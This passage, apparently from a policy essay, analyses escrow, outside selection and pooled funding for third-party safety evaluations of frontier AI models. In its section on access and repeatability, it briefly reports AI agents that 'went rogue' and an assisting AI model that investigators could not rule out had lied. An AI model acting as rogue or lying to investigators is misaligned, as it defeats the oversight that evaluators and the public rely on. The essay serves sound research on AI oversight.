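A developer could delay access, leaving the evaluator little time to spend the money. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators may get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days before a release. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

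In the example, the pre-release evaluation takes eight weeks and costs $1.5 million. If the developer gave access only in the last week, the evaluator could do about $187,500 of work, and more than $1.3 million would go unspent. Returning that money to the developer would reward the delay, although a large developer would benefit more from the shallow inspection. The contract could charge the developer for staff waiting for access, but this would protect the evaluator's income without improving the evaluation. A more useful rule would start the eight weeks when access begins and hold the release until they are over.

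Developers have good reasons for some delays. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, describes developers restricting access because they fear theft of their models or leaks of trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation of access disputes, which the adjudicator could provide. If a developer still refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the evaluator draw an adverse conclusion, as company auditors can when a client withholds evidence.

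The developer might instead ignore the top-up notice in May. If the evaluation had another month to run at $800,000, the remaining $500,000 would last less than three weeks. The daily penalty on a missing $1.5 million would be $15,000, about a thousandth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $5 billion a year. The ban on releasing the model would matter far more, but an evaluator would have to sue to enforce it, probably after the release. American AI developers generally don't need anyone's permission to release a model, whereas a property developer cannot build without the town's permission.

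For a company this size, depositing all $6 million in January would be simpler. Opening with $6 million instead of $2 million would cost the developer at most about $200,000 a year at 5% interest, and less if it received the interest on the account. Gradual top-ups make sense for a small builder with little cash, but a large AI developer would need them only when extra work exceeded the budget.

Escrow works best against a developer that disputes invoices to retaliate for a bad finding. In September the developer challenges the whole $600,000 bill for the incident investigation. The evaluator already has the money, and the adjudicator disallows only $30,000, or 5%. The developer pays 95% of the cost of the dispute, including the evaluator's time, so it cannot exhaust the evaluator by repeatedly filing complaints and losing them. New Jersey's statute gives engineers no such protection.

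The escrow account doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next year. If the evaluator expected $2 million in profit from future contracts, and a harsh report raised its chance of losing them by 40 percentage points, an honest but harsh report would still cost it an expected $800,000.

A fixed three-year contract that the developer could neither end early nor renew would remove most of this pressure. But the evaluator might still hope to be hired again later, and the developer would still choose the first evaluator, perhaps because it is lenient.

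The evaluator can misuse the account too. If 10% of the $5.1 million it billed were for work it had not done, it would gain about $510,000. Detailed timesheets would help, but hours are becoming a poor measure of the work because evaluators hand so much of it to AI agents. An evaluator could bill for a week of human analysis that an agent finished overnight using the developer's free credits. A fixed price for each planned evaluation would avoid this, but it would reward an evaluator for doing as little as possible unless someone else repeated part of the work. Hourly billing is probably still necessary for incidents, because nobody can predict their size.

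### Who should get the surplus

If the developer gets the $930,000 back, it has a reason to check bills carefully, but it also saves a dollar for every dollar of inspection it prevents. That is tolerable in New Jersey, where a builder has little control over the engineer's hours. An AI developer, however, controls the evaluator's access and can use that control to shorten the work.

The effect of carrying the surplus forward depends on whether it reduces the developer's next deposit or adds to the evaluator's next budget. A smaller deposit is almost as good for the developer as a refund. At 5% interest, $930,000 off next year's bill is worth about $886,000 today, so the developer keeps 95% of the incentive to obstruct. If the surplus is added to the budget instead, the evaluator has $6.93 million to spend next year and the developer has only postponed the inspection. The evaluator also has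 less reason to use up its budget in December, provided it expects to keep the contract. But a postponed inspection may come too late for the model it was meant to cover, and without a cap the balance could grow every year.

Sending the surplus to a common pool eliminates the developer's financial gain from delay. It also removes the developer's reason to question an inflated bill and gives the evaluator a reason to spend everything before the year ends. Whoever runs the pool would benefit from a large surplus, so they should not also decide disputes over the account.

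The best rule probably depends on why the money is left over. If the developer gave access late, the money for the missed work should go to a pool that pays for repeat evaluations of that developer's models. If the evaluator finished early, or the adjudicator disallowed some hours, the developer should get the money back. The adjudicator would have to decide which reason applied, but could do so largely from records of when access began.

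### How AI differs from factories and building sites

Gujarat had thousands of plants and dozens of audit firms, so losing one client mattered little to most auditors. Only about five companies develop frontier AI. An evaluator that earned $5.1 million from one of them would need a total income of $34 million to stay below the 15% threshold used for company auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, but evaluators could reduce their dependence by working for other kinds of company.

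Qualified evaluators are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, so a lottery could not sensibly assign a biosecurity group to look for scheming. Another body that had to repeat METR's study of four developers would have few people to choose from.

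Money also cannot buy the access these inspections depend on. A factory auditor needs to reach a pipe or chimney, while the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records, staff and models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited them to one week of an incident that had lasted two months. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A fully funded escrow account would not have changed either restriction.

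Even good formal access depends partly on goodwill, because a contract that guarantees interviews cannot easily make employees speak frankly. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Finally, AI evaluations are hard to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, explains that a second team may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the original scoring rules. A small change in wording can alter the result, and the model may answer even an identical question differently. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after the developer has replaced it.

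Investigations that rely on AI are even harder to check. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face affair, and that the investigators could not rule out that the model helping them had lied. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that its analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. A second team using the same model might repeat the mistake and appear to confirm the first team's findings.

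An escrow contract could make re-checking easier by requiring the developer to preserve each evaluated model and its logs for a year. It could also reserve 10% of the planned budget, or $500,000, for a second evaluator to repeat some of the most important tests using a different AI system. The adjudicator could choose those tests after the first evaluator submits its results, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be repeated.

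### Escrow alone, outside selection or a pool

An outside body could choose the evaluator without changing the rest of the escrow arrangement. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, to set standards and withdraw accreditation from poor performers. Such a body could also assign evaluators, choosing at random from those qualified in each subject. The developer could object only on narrow grounds, as applicants can in Massachusetts.

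A pool would replace the separate accounts with one fund. The table assumes that the pool's managers choose the evaluators and that each developer's contribution is fixed for the year.

| Move | Escrow alone | Escrow with outside selection | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer delays access | Saves money if the surplus returns | Saves money if the surplus returns | Saves no money, but still weakens the inspection |
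| Developer stops paying | Work stops when the balance runs out | Work stops when the balance runs out | Other contributions keep the work going |
| Developer disputes invoices | Adjudicator decides after payment | Adjudicator decides after payment | Developer receives no invoices |
| Developer wants a milder evaluator | Can hire one | Cannot choose one | Cannot choose one |
| Evaluator inflates its hours | Developer has a reason to object | Developer has a reason to object | Pool's managers must catch it |
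| Developer refuses access | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Escrow alone would help a small evaluator that cannot afford an unpaid bill, but it would do little for METR, which does not accept developers' money. Having an outside body choose the evaluator as well would help much more. In the example, this removes the $800,000 that honesty still costs the evaluator under escrow, as long as the body does not itself favour mild evaluators. The evaluator could still fear losing access, unless the developer had to give the same access to whichever evaluator the body assigned.

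The pool's main advantage over escrow with outside selection is that a developer's bill no longer depends on how thoroughly evaluators inspect it. Five developers contributing $6 million each would provide $30 million, enough to pay for repeat evaluations and keep a reserve. But without a compulsory levy, the pool would lose a fifth of its money if one developer left.

A pool would also spread the cost of one developer's carelessness across its competitors. If the $600,000 incident investigation were funded by equal contributions, the developer responsible would pay only $120,000. An AI scheme could instead separate shared costs from individual ones, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. A levy would fund planned evaluations, and each developer would pay the full cost of investigating its own incidents through an escrow account, so the investigator would not have to collect the money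 from the developer.
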